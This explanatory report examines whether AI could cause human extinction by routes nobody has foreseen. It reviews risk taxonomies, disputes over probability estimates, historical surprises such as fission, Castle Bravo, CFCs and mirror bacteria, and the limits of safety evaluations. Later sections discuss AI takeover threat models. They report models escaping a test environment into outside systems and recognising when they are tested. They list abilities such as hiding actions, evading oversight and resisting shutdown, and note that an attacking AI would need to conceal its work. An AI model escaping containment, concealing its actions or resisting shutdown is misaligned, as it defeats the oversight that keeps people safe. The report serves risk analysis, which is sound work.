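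| RAND, 2024 | AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes | Under AI, if AI was involved |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden and gradual loss of control; environmental and geopolitical risks | Nowhere, unless it resembled one of these |
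| Center on Long-Term Risk | Misuse of AI, including wars with new weapons | Under new weapons, if people used it in a war |

Other writers exclude unknown technologies on purpose. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda that Critch wrote with David Krueger, explicitly omits "hazardous deliverables", which are dangerous technologies that advanced AI could help people develop. Leaving them out made sense for an agenda about controlling AI systems, but a reader who took it for a full list of ways AI could cause extinction would miss the danger that most concerns Nielsen. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the causes that scholars consider plausible, includes a prediction that further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible, which would add to the list of known causes.

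A list of physical things can be both specific and complete only when a theory limits what can exist. By 1914 the physicist Henry Moseley had shown that each chemical element has a whole-number place in a sequence. Chemists could then identify the few places between aluminium and gold that had no known element. Nobody has a comparable theory of weapons, so nobody can tell what a list of them is missing.

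Any route to extinction by killing must deprive everybody of at least one of air, water, food, a bearable temperature and a body that still works. This list is close to complete because it depends on what people need, which a new invention won't change. Nobody can use it to predict a weapon, but governments can use it to choose protections that work against more than one cause. For example, a store of food in a remote place would help people survive a nuclear winter, a crop disease or a failed harvest whose cause nobody understood.

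## The view that a danger nobody can describe supports no estimate

The RAND team could calculate how much gas would make the Earth uninhabitable because they knew which gases to consider. Nobody can do the same for a route that nobody has conceived. Yet AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports, sometimes far higher, and these figures cover every route, including those nobody has listed.

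Some critics think probability estimates for an unforeseen route to extinction are meaningless. They often raise several objections together: nobody can test a claim about an unspecified route, nobody has a basis for giving it a probability, the same reasoning would justify fear of any technology, and an unforeseen rescue is just as possible as an unforeseen disaster. A person could accept any one of these objections and reject the others.

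### Taking the developers' word for it

In Prospect in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball complained that most coverage of Coxon and Hubinger assumed the people who make a technology must know best what it will do. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." A few weeks earlier, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) had argued that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable.

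A developer's poor record of prediction matters more for an unnamed danger than for a pandemic. An epidemiologist can check a developer's claims about a pathogen. If the developer says only that an AI will find some way to kill us, listeners have little to go on except the developer's judgement, and a poor record is a good reason to give that judgement less weight. But the record isn't evidence that the danger is small, because people have underestimated AI as well as overestimated it.

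### Can anyone test the claim?

No search could refute the claim that there is a route to extinction nobody has thought of, because there would always be somewhere else to look. If such a route did kill everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

Vagueness alone doesn't make a claim unscientific. Nobody could refute the statement "there is a species of beetle that nobody has described", yet biologists rightly believe it because they describe new beetles every year. There is no similar record for unforeseen routes to extinction, because humanity has never gone extinct.

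In a 2023 Noema article, the computer scientist Blake Richards and three colleagues tried to make the danger testable by asking what would have to happen first. They identified three ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing for resources, hunting or over-consumption, and changing the environment. They concluded that AI could do none of these on its own. Before an AI could decide that people were superfluous, for example, somebody would have to automate the whole economy, from mines to chip factories.

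Richards and his colleagues mention the Late Devonian extinction to show that the more intelligent species doesn't always win, but it also supports the other side. Around 370 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species. The Earth had never had forests before, so a list of how earlier extinctions happened would not have included this cause.

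They accept that a rogue superintelligence could cause extinction but call it extremely unlikely. They also write that the unknowns "grow exponentially" as people forecast further ahead. If so, that is a reason to doubt both confident reassurance and confident alarm about the distant future.

### Is there any basis for a number?

The most detailed criticism of these estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The forecaster can use past cases, as car insurers do, use a theory, or, failing both, ask people to trust their judgement. Astronomers combine past cases and theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They work out how often large impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use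 data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust an impact would raise.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that there are no comparable cases and no reliable theory from which to estimate the risk of human extinction by AI, so the estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the 2022 forecasting tournament that Clancy also used. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI by 2100, but a quarter of the experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

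Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on other questions would show whose judgement to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, to show reliably that this forecaster is worse. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who habitually exaggerates small risks.

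That goes too far. It takes so many forecasts because the two people disagree about only one event in a hundred. Someone could instead ask the exaggerator about 300 unrelated rare events. If each really had a 1% chance, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened, so if none did, that would expose the exaggeration. But a forecaster who passed this test would have shown skill with rare events in general, and Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that skill in one field may not carry over to another, would still apply. For example, nobody should believe a brilliant election forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year.

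Unforeseen routes make the risk even harder to estimate. A forecaster with a good model of AI risk would still have to allow for the chance that the model was wrong, and couldn't calculate that chance from the model itself. Methods exist for making this allowance, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the result is bound to be a guess.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can still help governments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a guessed probability isn't one, though they don't object to the forecasts as an academic exercise. They therefore want policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

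A reader asked whether uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict AI development. That may be a good rule for governments, but it doesn't affect how likely extinction is. They also write that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about uncertain probabilities.

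### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen used this kind of uncertainty to argue against halting AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he wrote that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring, and that nobody can foresee where AI will lead either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely and extinction is one distant possibility among many. He supported alignment work and had funded some of it. But he thought people couldn't keep things as they were, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway. He also thought AI at least offered immense benefits.

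The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, where he named the fallacy of arguing that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He gave the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that shouldn't reassure anyone.

Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejected three:

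- **Extinction is historically rare.** About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have failed to kill everyone. But Alexander could answer that each time a more intelligent human species appeared, the earlier one died out. The two comparisons give opposite results, and somebody would have to argue for one over the other.
- **Extinction is only one of many outcomes.** People could list a hundred things the aliens might do, including handing out gingerbread for religious reasons, but a longer list wouldn't make the aliens any less likely to kill us.
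- **Nobody has proved the danger.** Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some doctors treated a lack of evidence that the virus spread between people as evidence that it didn't.

The reply shows that ignorance is no reason to think the odds are low. Cowen is right that each specific scenario is unlikely, but "extinction by some unforeseen route" covers a great many scenarios. If there were a thousand mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a 0.01% chance, the chance that one of them would happen would be 10%.

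It doesn't make the odds high, though, because nobody knows how many such scenarios there are or how likely each one is. Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a 50% chance. Applied to AI, this rule contradicts itself, because someone who knew nothing would have to give a 50% chance each to AI killing everyone, making everyone rich and changing very little, which adds up to 150%. The answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities, which is the same fault Alexander found in counting outcomes.

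Alexander's starship is also frightening partly because people would know that its builders could travel between stars, which humans can't do. He put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, and said he had thought about the question a lot. That figure depends on arguments about AI that he doesn't set out in his reply to Cowen.

Cowen's point that there is no stable alternative is about what to do rather than how likely extinction is, and none of the three versions includes it. Someone could accept a 33% risk and still agree with Cowen that international cooperation would fail and that a pause would only let China take the lead. But even if great change is unavoidable, its timing and the amount of preparation can still vary.

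### Would the same reasoning condemn every technology?

Something unforeseen might go wrong with any invention. Cowen jokes that people could have objected to fire because it can kill everyone. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a similar objection to one of its arguments, that the argument doesn't show AI to be unusually dangerous for a desirable technology.

As in the urn model, humanity's survival so far limits how dangerous the average invention can be. If each of Alexander's hundred major inventions had carried a 10% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 38,000. So anyone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction needs a reason to think it is more dangerous than those inventions were.

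People who worry about AI do have reasons that critics can examine, such as the possibility that it will make plans of its own or speed up every science at once. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek power. He argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity needs a strong version of this idea, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If he is right, the view that a superintelligence would want people out of its way loses much of its support, but the danger that people will misuse a discovery is unchanged.

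Thorstad has also criticised people who skip this work. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he describes a "nontrivial probability gambit", in which somebody gives an implausible claim a modest probability without new evidence, and the enormous stakes then make the expected value huge. He quotes a blogger who gives a 0.01% chance to a future with 10^52 happy people, or 10^48 in expectation. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^20 would then be worth 10^28 lives. Thorstad replies that anybody can invent such scenarios. In his "time of carols", everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and he would give that a probability below 10^-100.

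Richards and his colleagues compare worry about AI extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction is infinitely bad too, any chance of it, however small, outweighs every other concern. They ask why people who accept this don't want to bomb data centres.

These are good objections to arguments that multiply a tiny probability by a vast number of future lives, but Hubinger's figure would matter even without counting future lives. A 10% chance of losing the eight billion people alive now is 800 million expected deaths, and even a 0.01% chance is 800,000. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone has good grounds for the probability.

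The philosopher Richard Chappell, whom Thorstad accuses of using the gambit, denies it. He says he was only explaining that an unlikely claim can still matter, as the chance of a house fire matters to someone buying insurance. He adds that people disagree about which claims are implausible, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default. Thorstad expects tiny probabilities because there are countless strong claims about the future and most of them exclude one another. This reasoning works well against the carols but less well against the claim that some unforeseen route exists, because that claim is so unspecific.

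### Unforeseen rescues

A reader of Astral Codex Ten joked that a fleet of Vogons, the aliens who demolish the Earth in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, might already be on its way, and that rapidly developing AI might be our only hope. The reader admitted that there is no evidence for this, but said there is none against it either. The serious point is that if people can count harms that nobody can describe, they should also count rescues that nobody can describe, and perhaps the two cancel out. Cowen argues more soberly that AI could help with other existential risks.

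Extinction can't be undone, which is a strong reason not to treat it like an ordinary loss. If a cure for cancer arrives ten years late, many people die who could have lived, but later generations still get the cure. Extinction would leave no later generations. For the same reason, saving humanity from some other extinction would matter just as much, so irreversibility doesn't justify giving more weight to an AI that kills everyone than to an AI that saves everyone.

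AI can't save people from more danger than there is, so the size of the other dangers might show whether the extinction risk AI removes could balance the risk it poses. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural dangers such as asteroids had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been less than 1 in 10 trillion. At 0.1% per century, it would have been about 5%. This suggests that the natural risk is below 0.1% per century, though it is a rough guide because only survivors can do the calculation. Saving people from natural dangers therefore couldn't balance even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone this century. AI would also have to save people from dangers they created, such as nuclear war or engineered pathogens, which are too recent for this kind of calculation.

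People can also wait for AI to protect them from other dangers if those dangers aren't urgent. Suppose the other dangers add up to a 5% risk of extinction per century, and AI would remove all of it. Delaying AI by ten years would then add about half a percentage point to the risk of extinction. The delay would still make extinction less likely overall if the extra preparation lowered the risk from AI itself by more than that.

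Cowen also distrusts the pessimists because he thinks disasters are easier to describe, since destroying is easier than creating, and that people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into gloom. But if destroying is easier, unforeseen disasters may also be more likely than unforeseen rescues. Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, thinks the bias is the opposite. She draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima about a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. In her account, the people accelerating AI picture its benefits in rich detail, while loss of control remains abstract. Neither bias shows whether unforeseen disasters or rescues are more likely, or gives any reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

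The Vogons are also a poor match for AI. There is no sign of Vogons, whereas AI exists and companies are openly trying to make it more capable. In another exchange among the same readers, a sceptic accepted that extrapolating from science differs from making something up, but considered predictions of superintelligence made up. The comparison with Vogons still holds for someone who agrees with that.

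### Could a real risk be invisible to science?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. This is an extinction-level version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They ask what a scientific model would need before it could help settle whether the hypothesis is true, and take no position themselves.

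They explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice says her rocket will land on the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's argument, however accurate it is otherwise. So people can work out what a useful model must contain without knowing whether Alice or Bob is right.

They apply this to an argument much like Yudkowsky and Soares's. In that argument, people can't specify their values perfectly, so an AI ends up with a slightly wrong goal and uses up what humans need to live. Restrictions wouldn't hold a sufficiently powerful AI, because it could work through other people, copy itself, break the restrictions or do something nobody foresaw. Each step depends on something being true of the model.

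| What the model must have | An example that falls short |
|---|---|
| A serious attempt to represent reality | Chess as a model of a medieval war |
| Human concerns that aren't just labels | A game with one action called "help" and another called "harm" |
| Surroundings that the AI can change or dismantle | A virtual conference centre full of fixed objects |
| An outcome that stands for human extinction | A racing game in which the worst result is a crashed boat |
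| At least one way around restrictions: other agents that react flexibly, self-copying, restrictions the AI can tamper with, or events its designer didn't know were possible | A model of the Earth built in Minecraft |

A mathematical proof would also require experts to find the AI's near-optimal strategies and show that they are near-optimal. Experts can do this for some kinds of poker but not for the real world. Each condition in the table makes the model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all of them would be too complex to solve. Experiments might require increasingly powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the hypothesis were true. The researchers conclude that existing scientific methods might be unable to establish whether the risk of extinction from AI is real.

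The lack of proof gives sceptics only a weak argument, because a real danger might not have produced any. Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate and thinks that, if the danger were real, there would have been a 5% chance of a scientific demonstration by now. The lack of one should lower their estimate only to about 9.5%. But people who are worried can't count the lack of proof in their favour either, since it is what everyone would expect if there were no danger.

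Kovarik and colleagues also reach only a tentative conclusion, that a suitable model may have to be highly complex. They leave open whether researchers could split the question into smaller, answerable ones. They assume an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, which may be impossible, and they don't consider deliberate misuse.

To be useful for studying unforeseen routes, the model must contain events its designer didn't know were possible. This happened by accident in Coast Runners, a boat-racing game in which an AI found that it could score more by going in circles than by finishing the race. Kovarik and colleagues point out that an experimenter can do this on purpose by hiding some of a game's rules from the AI's designer. One team could hide a dangerous rule, and another could write the restrictions without knowing about it. The experiment would measure how often an AI finds a route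 its designers missed when one exists, but not how many such routes exist in the real world.

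## Whether an unnamed danger would be noticed in time

If somebody identifies a route to extinction early enough, governments can prepare for it. Scientists have several times discovered a danger that nobody had anticipated. Six of these cases give some idea of who notices such dangers first, how long before they become real, and whether people use that time to prepare.

### Nuclear fission

In 1913 H. G. Wells wrote a novel about a war in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. Szilard read it in 1932 and regarded it as fiction. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction on September 12, 1933, the day after Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine. The first atomic bomb exploded on July 16, 1945, almost twelve years later.

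Szilard's idea was incomplete in 1933. He needed an element that gives off two neutrons for each one it absorbs, and he didn't know whether any element did. He first suspected beryllium, which turned out to be useless. He then wanted to test all 92 known elements, which he thought would cost about £2,000, but other physicists weren't enthusiastic. The reactor that worked on December 2, 1942 relied on the fission of uranium, which chemists in Berlin discovered only in December 1938. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article therefore gives Szilard too much credit when it claims that his concept worked the first time anyone tried it. An official who read his secret patent in 1936 would have found a reactor with no known fuel, and could reasonably have ignored it.

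Other experts missed the danger when it was in front of them. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium atoms without realising it and thought they had made new elements. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a later exchange in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page of their book's online supplement. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about chain reactions, Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that he meant a remote possibility, about 10%, which Rabi didn't consider remote.

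Szilard assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and in 1939 he persuaded Einstein to warn Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb. That letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, according to Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons*, so the warning helped to produce the weapon. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a 72-page study by Katja Grace of whether Szilard, as people often claim, predicted a dangerous technology years ahead and successfully reduced the risk. His prediction is easier to defend than the claim that he reduced the risk. He was later glad that he hadn't begun searching for the right element while he lived in Britain, because success there might have given Germany the bomb first.

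### Two calculations about bombs

The physicists who built the atomic bomb also looked for ways it could go wrong. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse, which would release more heat and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, because the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. The physicists then had about three years to check his answer before the first test. The best-known written version of the calculation dates from August 1946, a year after the test. It still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and rested on few measurements.

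Bethe was right, but physicists from the same laboratory later made a serious mistake in a similar calculation. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got about 15. More than half of the lithium in the bomb was a form they had expected to contribute almost nothing, but it reacted strongly. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone, and one of the boat's crew died that September. The islanders lived in the fallout for two days or more before the US Navy evacuated them.

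For both calculations, physicists had to decide which nuclear reactions mattered and calculate how much energy they would release. For the Castle Bravo test in 1954, they left out a reaction that mattered, and they could not have discovered the omission from their results. A comparable omission in 1942 might have led to human extinction. Two cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but Castle Bravo is a good reason not to treat a careful calculation as certain.

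### Ozone loss and nuclear winter

People sometimes live with a danger for decades before anyone recognises it. Manufacturers began selling CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1930s, and valued them because they are non-toxic and don't burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. They expected the ozone layer to thin gradually around the world.

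In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but software had flagged them as probable errors because nobody expected readings that low. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, thought people had been lucky. CFCs destroy ozone with chlorine, and bromine is roughly a hundred times as destructive, atom for atom. Crutzen argued that if manufacturers had developed bromine compounds instead, an ozone hole could have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

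Crutzen was also among the first to see the danger of nuclear winter. In 1982 he and John Birks pointed out that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could darken much of the Northern Hemisphere, and a group that included Carl Sagan published climate calculations the following year. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had owned thousands of warheads for more than twenty years. Seeing the danger required no new physics, since everybody knew that bombs start fires and that smoke blocks sunlight. But military planners had never accounted for this effect, which might be the deadliest of a nuclear war.

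Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. Mikhail Gorbachev said that research on nuclear winter had encouraged him to seek disarmament. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 nuclear warheads to about 12,000, though the end of the Cold War probably explains most of the decline.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Evolution can't produce such an organism by small steps, so the danger will exist only if somebody builds one.

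WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, evolved to recognise ordinary molecules and might fail to recognise mirror ones. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. Doctors would have only a few existing antibiotics to try, and even with new treatments for people, nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

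Scientists first warned in 1992 against making mirror organisms, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. The warning had little effect. *Biological risk from the mirror world* reports that when a WIRED journalist asked the biologist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he at first replied that they couldn't infect us. The EU, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

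Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* describes how scientists then discussed the danger for some time in small private meetings. In December 2024, 38 of them, including Church, published a warning in the journal Science, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the dangers were not extraordinary. Some of them had previously worked on making mirror life.

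Nobody has reported building a mirror cell since. In February 2026 WHO said the ability to build one was at least a decade away, and in July BBC Science Focus gave a range of 10 to 30 years. The scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, but they have become more worried about work with other aims. Some laboratories make mirror-image molecules as possible drugs, others are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and someone who combined the two might be able to make a mirror cell. In November *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that it may now be possible to detect mirror life, which would help if somebody built it in secret.

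Officials have mostly produced advice. A British roundtable in January 2025 recommended clearly distinguishing mirror molecules from anything that can copy itself, according to the UK Government's *Mirror life* note. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation. United Nations University reports that the UN's scientific advisers want a global forum to agree on red lines well before mirror life is feasible.

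Scientists still disagree about where to draw those lines. Some would forbid anyone to make a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, while others think it would be useful for making drugs. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that works with mirror proteins, wants the line drawn well short of a living cell, so that a small violation doesn't put the world at risk.

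The danger from mirror bacteria may be smaller than the warning suggests. The National Academies' workshop report *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records varying views and a shortage of the evidence needed for a proper assessment. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that some mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. If he is right, the warning was a false alarm, but it did little harm, because mirror bacteria have few uses that mirror molecules don't already have.

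### How much warning people had

The table measures warning from the date when a specialist first described the danger to the date when it could do its harm.

| Danger | Who saw it first | Warning | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs | Szilard, 1933 | Almost 12 years | Kept the idea secret, then built the bomb |
| Burning the atmosphere | Teller, 1942 | 3 years before the first test | Calculated that it wouldn't happen, and went ahead |
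| Castle Bravo's extra yield | Nobody | None | Evacuated islanders after the fallout arrived |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | Molina and Rowland, 1974 | About 5 years before the Antarctic hole began to form, but over 40 years after CFCs went on sale | Phased out CFCs under a 1987 treaty |
| Nuclear winter | Crutzen and Birks, 1982 | None; they were over 20 years late | Studied it, and later cut arsenals, partly for other reasons |
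| Mirror bacteria | Scientists in 1992, with the first full assessment in 2024 | Over 40 years, if WHO's estimate is right | Called on everyone not to build them; governments are considering rules |

A scientist who listed dangers in 1930 would probably have included none of these. That is a reason to doubt that today's list will still be complete in thirty years. However, none of the six has caused extinction, and in four cases a few specialists saw the danger before it was real, usually because they were working on the technology or something close to it.

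Having time also did not guarantee that people would use it well. Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb twelve years before atomic bombs destroyed two cities. The most successful response was to CFCs, even though the warning was among the shortest.

These six cases are famous because somebody eventually noticed the danger, and the table can't include dangers that nobody has noticed. It also leaves out many false alarms, because people forget warnings that come to nothing. "Four out of six" is therefore not a success rate, and six other cases could give a very different score.

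The warning times also come from periods when humans did the research. If AI made such work ten times as fast, the almost twelve years from Szilard's idea to the bomb would shrink to about 14 months. The 13 years from Molina and Rowland's paper to the Montreal Protocol would shrink much less, because much of that time was spent persuading companies and governments.

### What survivors can't learn from their own past

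The table can only include dangers that humanity survived, because extinction would have left nobody to make it. The absence of extinction from the table is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

Suppose a certain kind of disaster strikes half of 1,000 planets like Earth, and people survive on only a tenth of the planets it strikes. That leaves 550 planets with historians, and on 50 of these the historians find the disaster in their records. If they treated those records as a fair sample, they would put the chance of the disaster at about 9%, when it was 50%. If nobody ever survives such a disaster, no historian finds one on record, whether it strikes one planet in 1,000 or 999.

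*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) puts this reasoning into a toy model. If a disaster has probability P, and people survive it with probability Q, then the share of surviving worlds that have been through one is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true probability divided by this share measures how overconfident the survivors will be. This ratio is 5.5 in the example, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The survivors' records are therefore least reliable for the disasters most likely to kill everyone. The paper's title refers to the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. A much smaller impact might not have made room for mammals to take over, and a much larger one might have killed the mammals too, so people were bound to find an impact of roughly the right size in their past.

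Survival may still be some evidence of safety. A prisoner who is alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he would have been dead and unable to wonder about it otherwise. Philosophers disagree about whether the same reasoning works for a whole species. If it does, humanity's survival so far counts against the higher risks in the urn model; if not, it is almost no evidence of how often inventions cause extinction.

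A better approach is to look for evidence that would exist whether or not humanity had survived. For asteroids, scientists can count craters on the Moon, but inventions have left no such record. The nearest substitute is to count the inventions that have killed a tenth or half of humanity, since enough people would have survived to record them. There have been none. This is fairly good evidence about dangers that come in all sizes, such as bombs, but poor evidence about anything like a burning atmosphere, which would have killed either everyone or nobody.

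### What AI companies look for

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks in which they name a few dangers, set a level of AI ability at which each becomes serious, and promise stronger safeguards at that level.

Under the April 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It adds a danger to this list only if the danger meets five criteria. Two of these are that somebody can identify the chain of causes that would lead to severe harm and that somebody can measure the ability involved. An unforeseen route can't meet either. In the original 2023 version, OpenAI had promised to keep searching for kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody yet knew about. The revised version has a second list, of dangers that need more research before the company tracks them, but OpenAI has already named these dangers too.

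Anthropic's policy has set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI that can automate AI research. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers similar dangers and adds cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and models that undermine human control. Both companies revise their lists from time to time, but they can add a new danger only after somebody has recognised it.

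The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires more. It names four risks: weapons of the kinds on Anthropic's list, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must also draw up their own list of other large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society. Their tests must include open-ended exploration, meant to find unexpected behaviour as well as to measure abilities they already worry about. They must also report serious incidents to regulators. These rules come close to requiring companies to look for unnamed dangers, though nobody can specify how much looking would be enough.

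### What tests can miss

Any test starts with somebody's idea of what might go wrong. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that this is one of several limits that more thorough testing can't remove. Both authors work at MIRI, but their argument doesn't depend on the conclusions of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the testers didn't know how to get the best out of it. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them after several attempts. The original testers greatly underestimated this ability even though they knew exactly which ability they were looking for.

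Unnamed dangers are even harder to notice, because nobody writes a test for an ability they haven't imagined. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that also learns from genetic data and identifies biological threats that no human has thought of. When a model might be hiding an ability, developers sometimes train it to do its best at the relevant task. This training requires examples of the task done well, which don't exist for a new kind of threat.

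Many safety frameworks rely on a safety buffer. Developers expect a milder ability, a precursor, to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to strengthen their safeguards when they see it. This works only if the gap between the two is wide enough. Suppose a precursor appears four months before the dangerous ability, and a company tests its models every six months. If the timing is random, a test has a two in three chance of falling within the gap. If progress doubles in speed, the gap shrinks to two months and the chance to one in three. Barnett and Thiergart add that the two abilities might appear together, for instance if a new training method produced both, in which case no testing schedule would help.

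Tests can miss dangers, and they can also reveal them by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test meant to measure their cybersecurity skill and into Hugging Face's systems, which showed that the test environment couldn't contain them. Coxon has remarked that models can recognise when researchers are testing them. This is more troubling for evidence from tests, since good behaviour in a test may then reveal little about behaviour elsewhere.

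But testers can check for the abilities an AI would need without knowing what route it would take. Axios lists long-term planning, hiding actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown as abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before it could escape human control. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. An AI with a plan nobody has imagined would still need most of these abilities, just as the RAND team's four capabilities apply to more than the three weapons it considered.

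That approach would miss the danger that worries Nielsen, because an obedient and honest AI could pass every test on the Axios list and still help a scientist make a ruinous discovery. Someone has to understand the discovery to recognise the danger. In most of the historical cases, experts who had done related work raised the alarm. Barnett and Thiergart fear that if AI automates research, humans may no longer understand the research well enough to know what to test for. AI might also help by checking new results for dangerous combinations that no single specialist would notice, though people would then depend on the AI to recognise the danger and report it.

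Even loss of control, a danger that already has a name, has no agreed set of warning signs. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear consensus about which abilities could lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs would be. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting it.

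### Slow threats and hidden ones

The two routes to extinction that the RAND team could not rule out would probably take a long time. An attacker would have to make huge quantities of gas, or track down isolated communities after a pandemic. In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that an AI would therefore have to hide its actions long enough to succeed. According to The Sociable, an AI using the gases would also have to hide their effects. *Extinction of the human species* treats this as a general requirement, since a threat can kill everyone only if people either don't learn about it or don't respond well enough.

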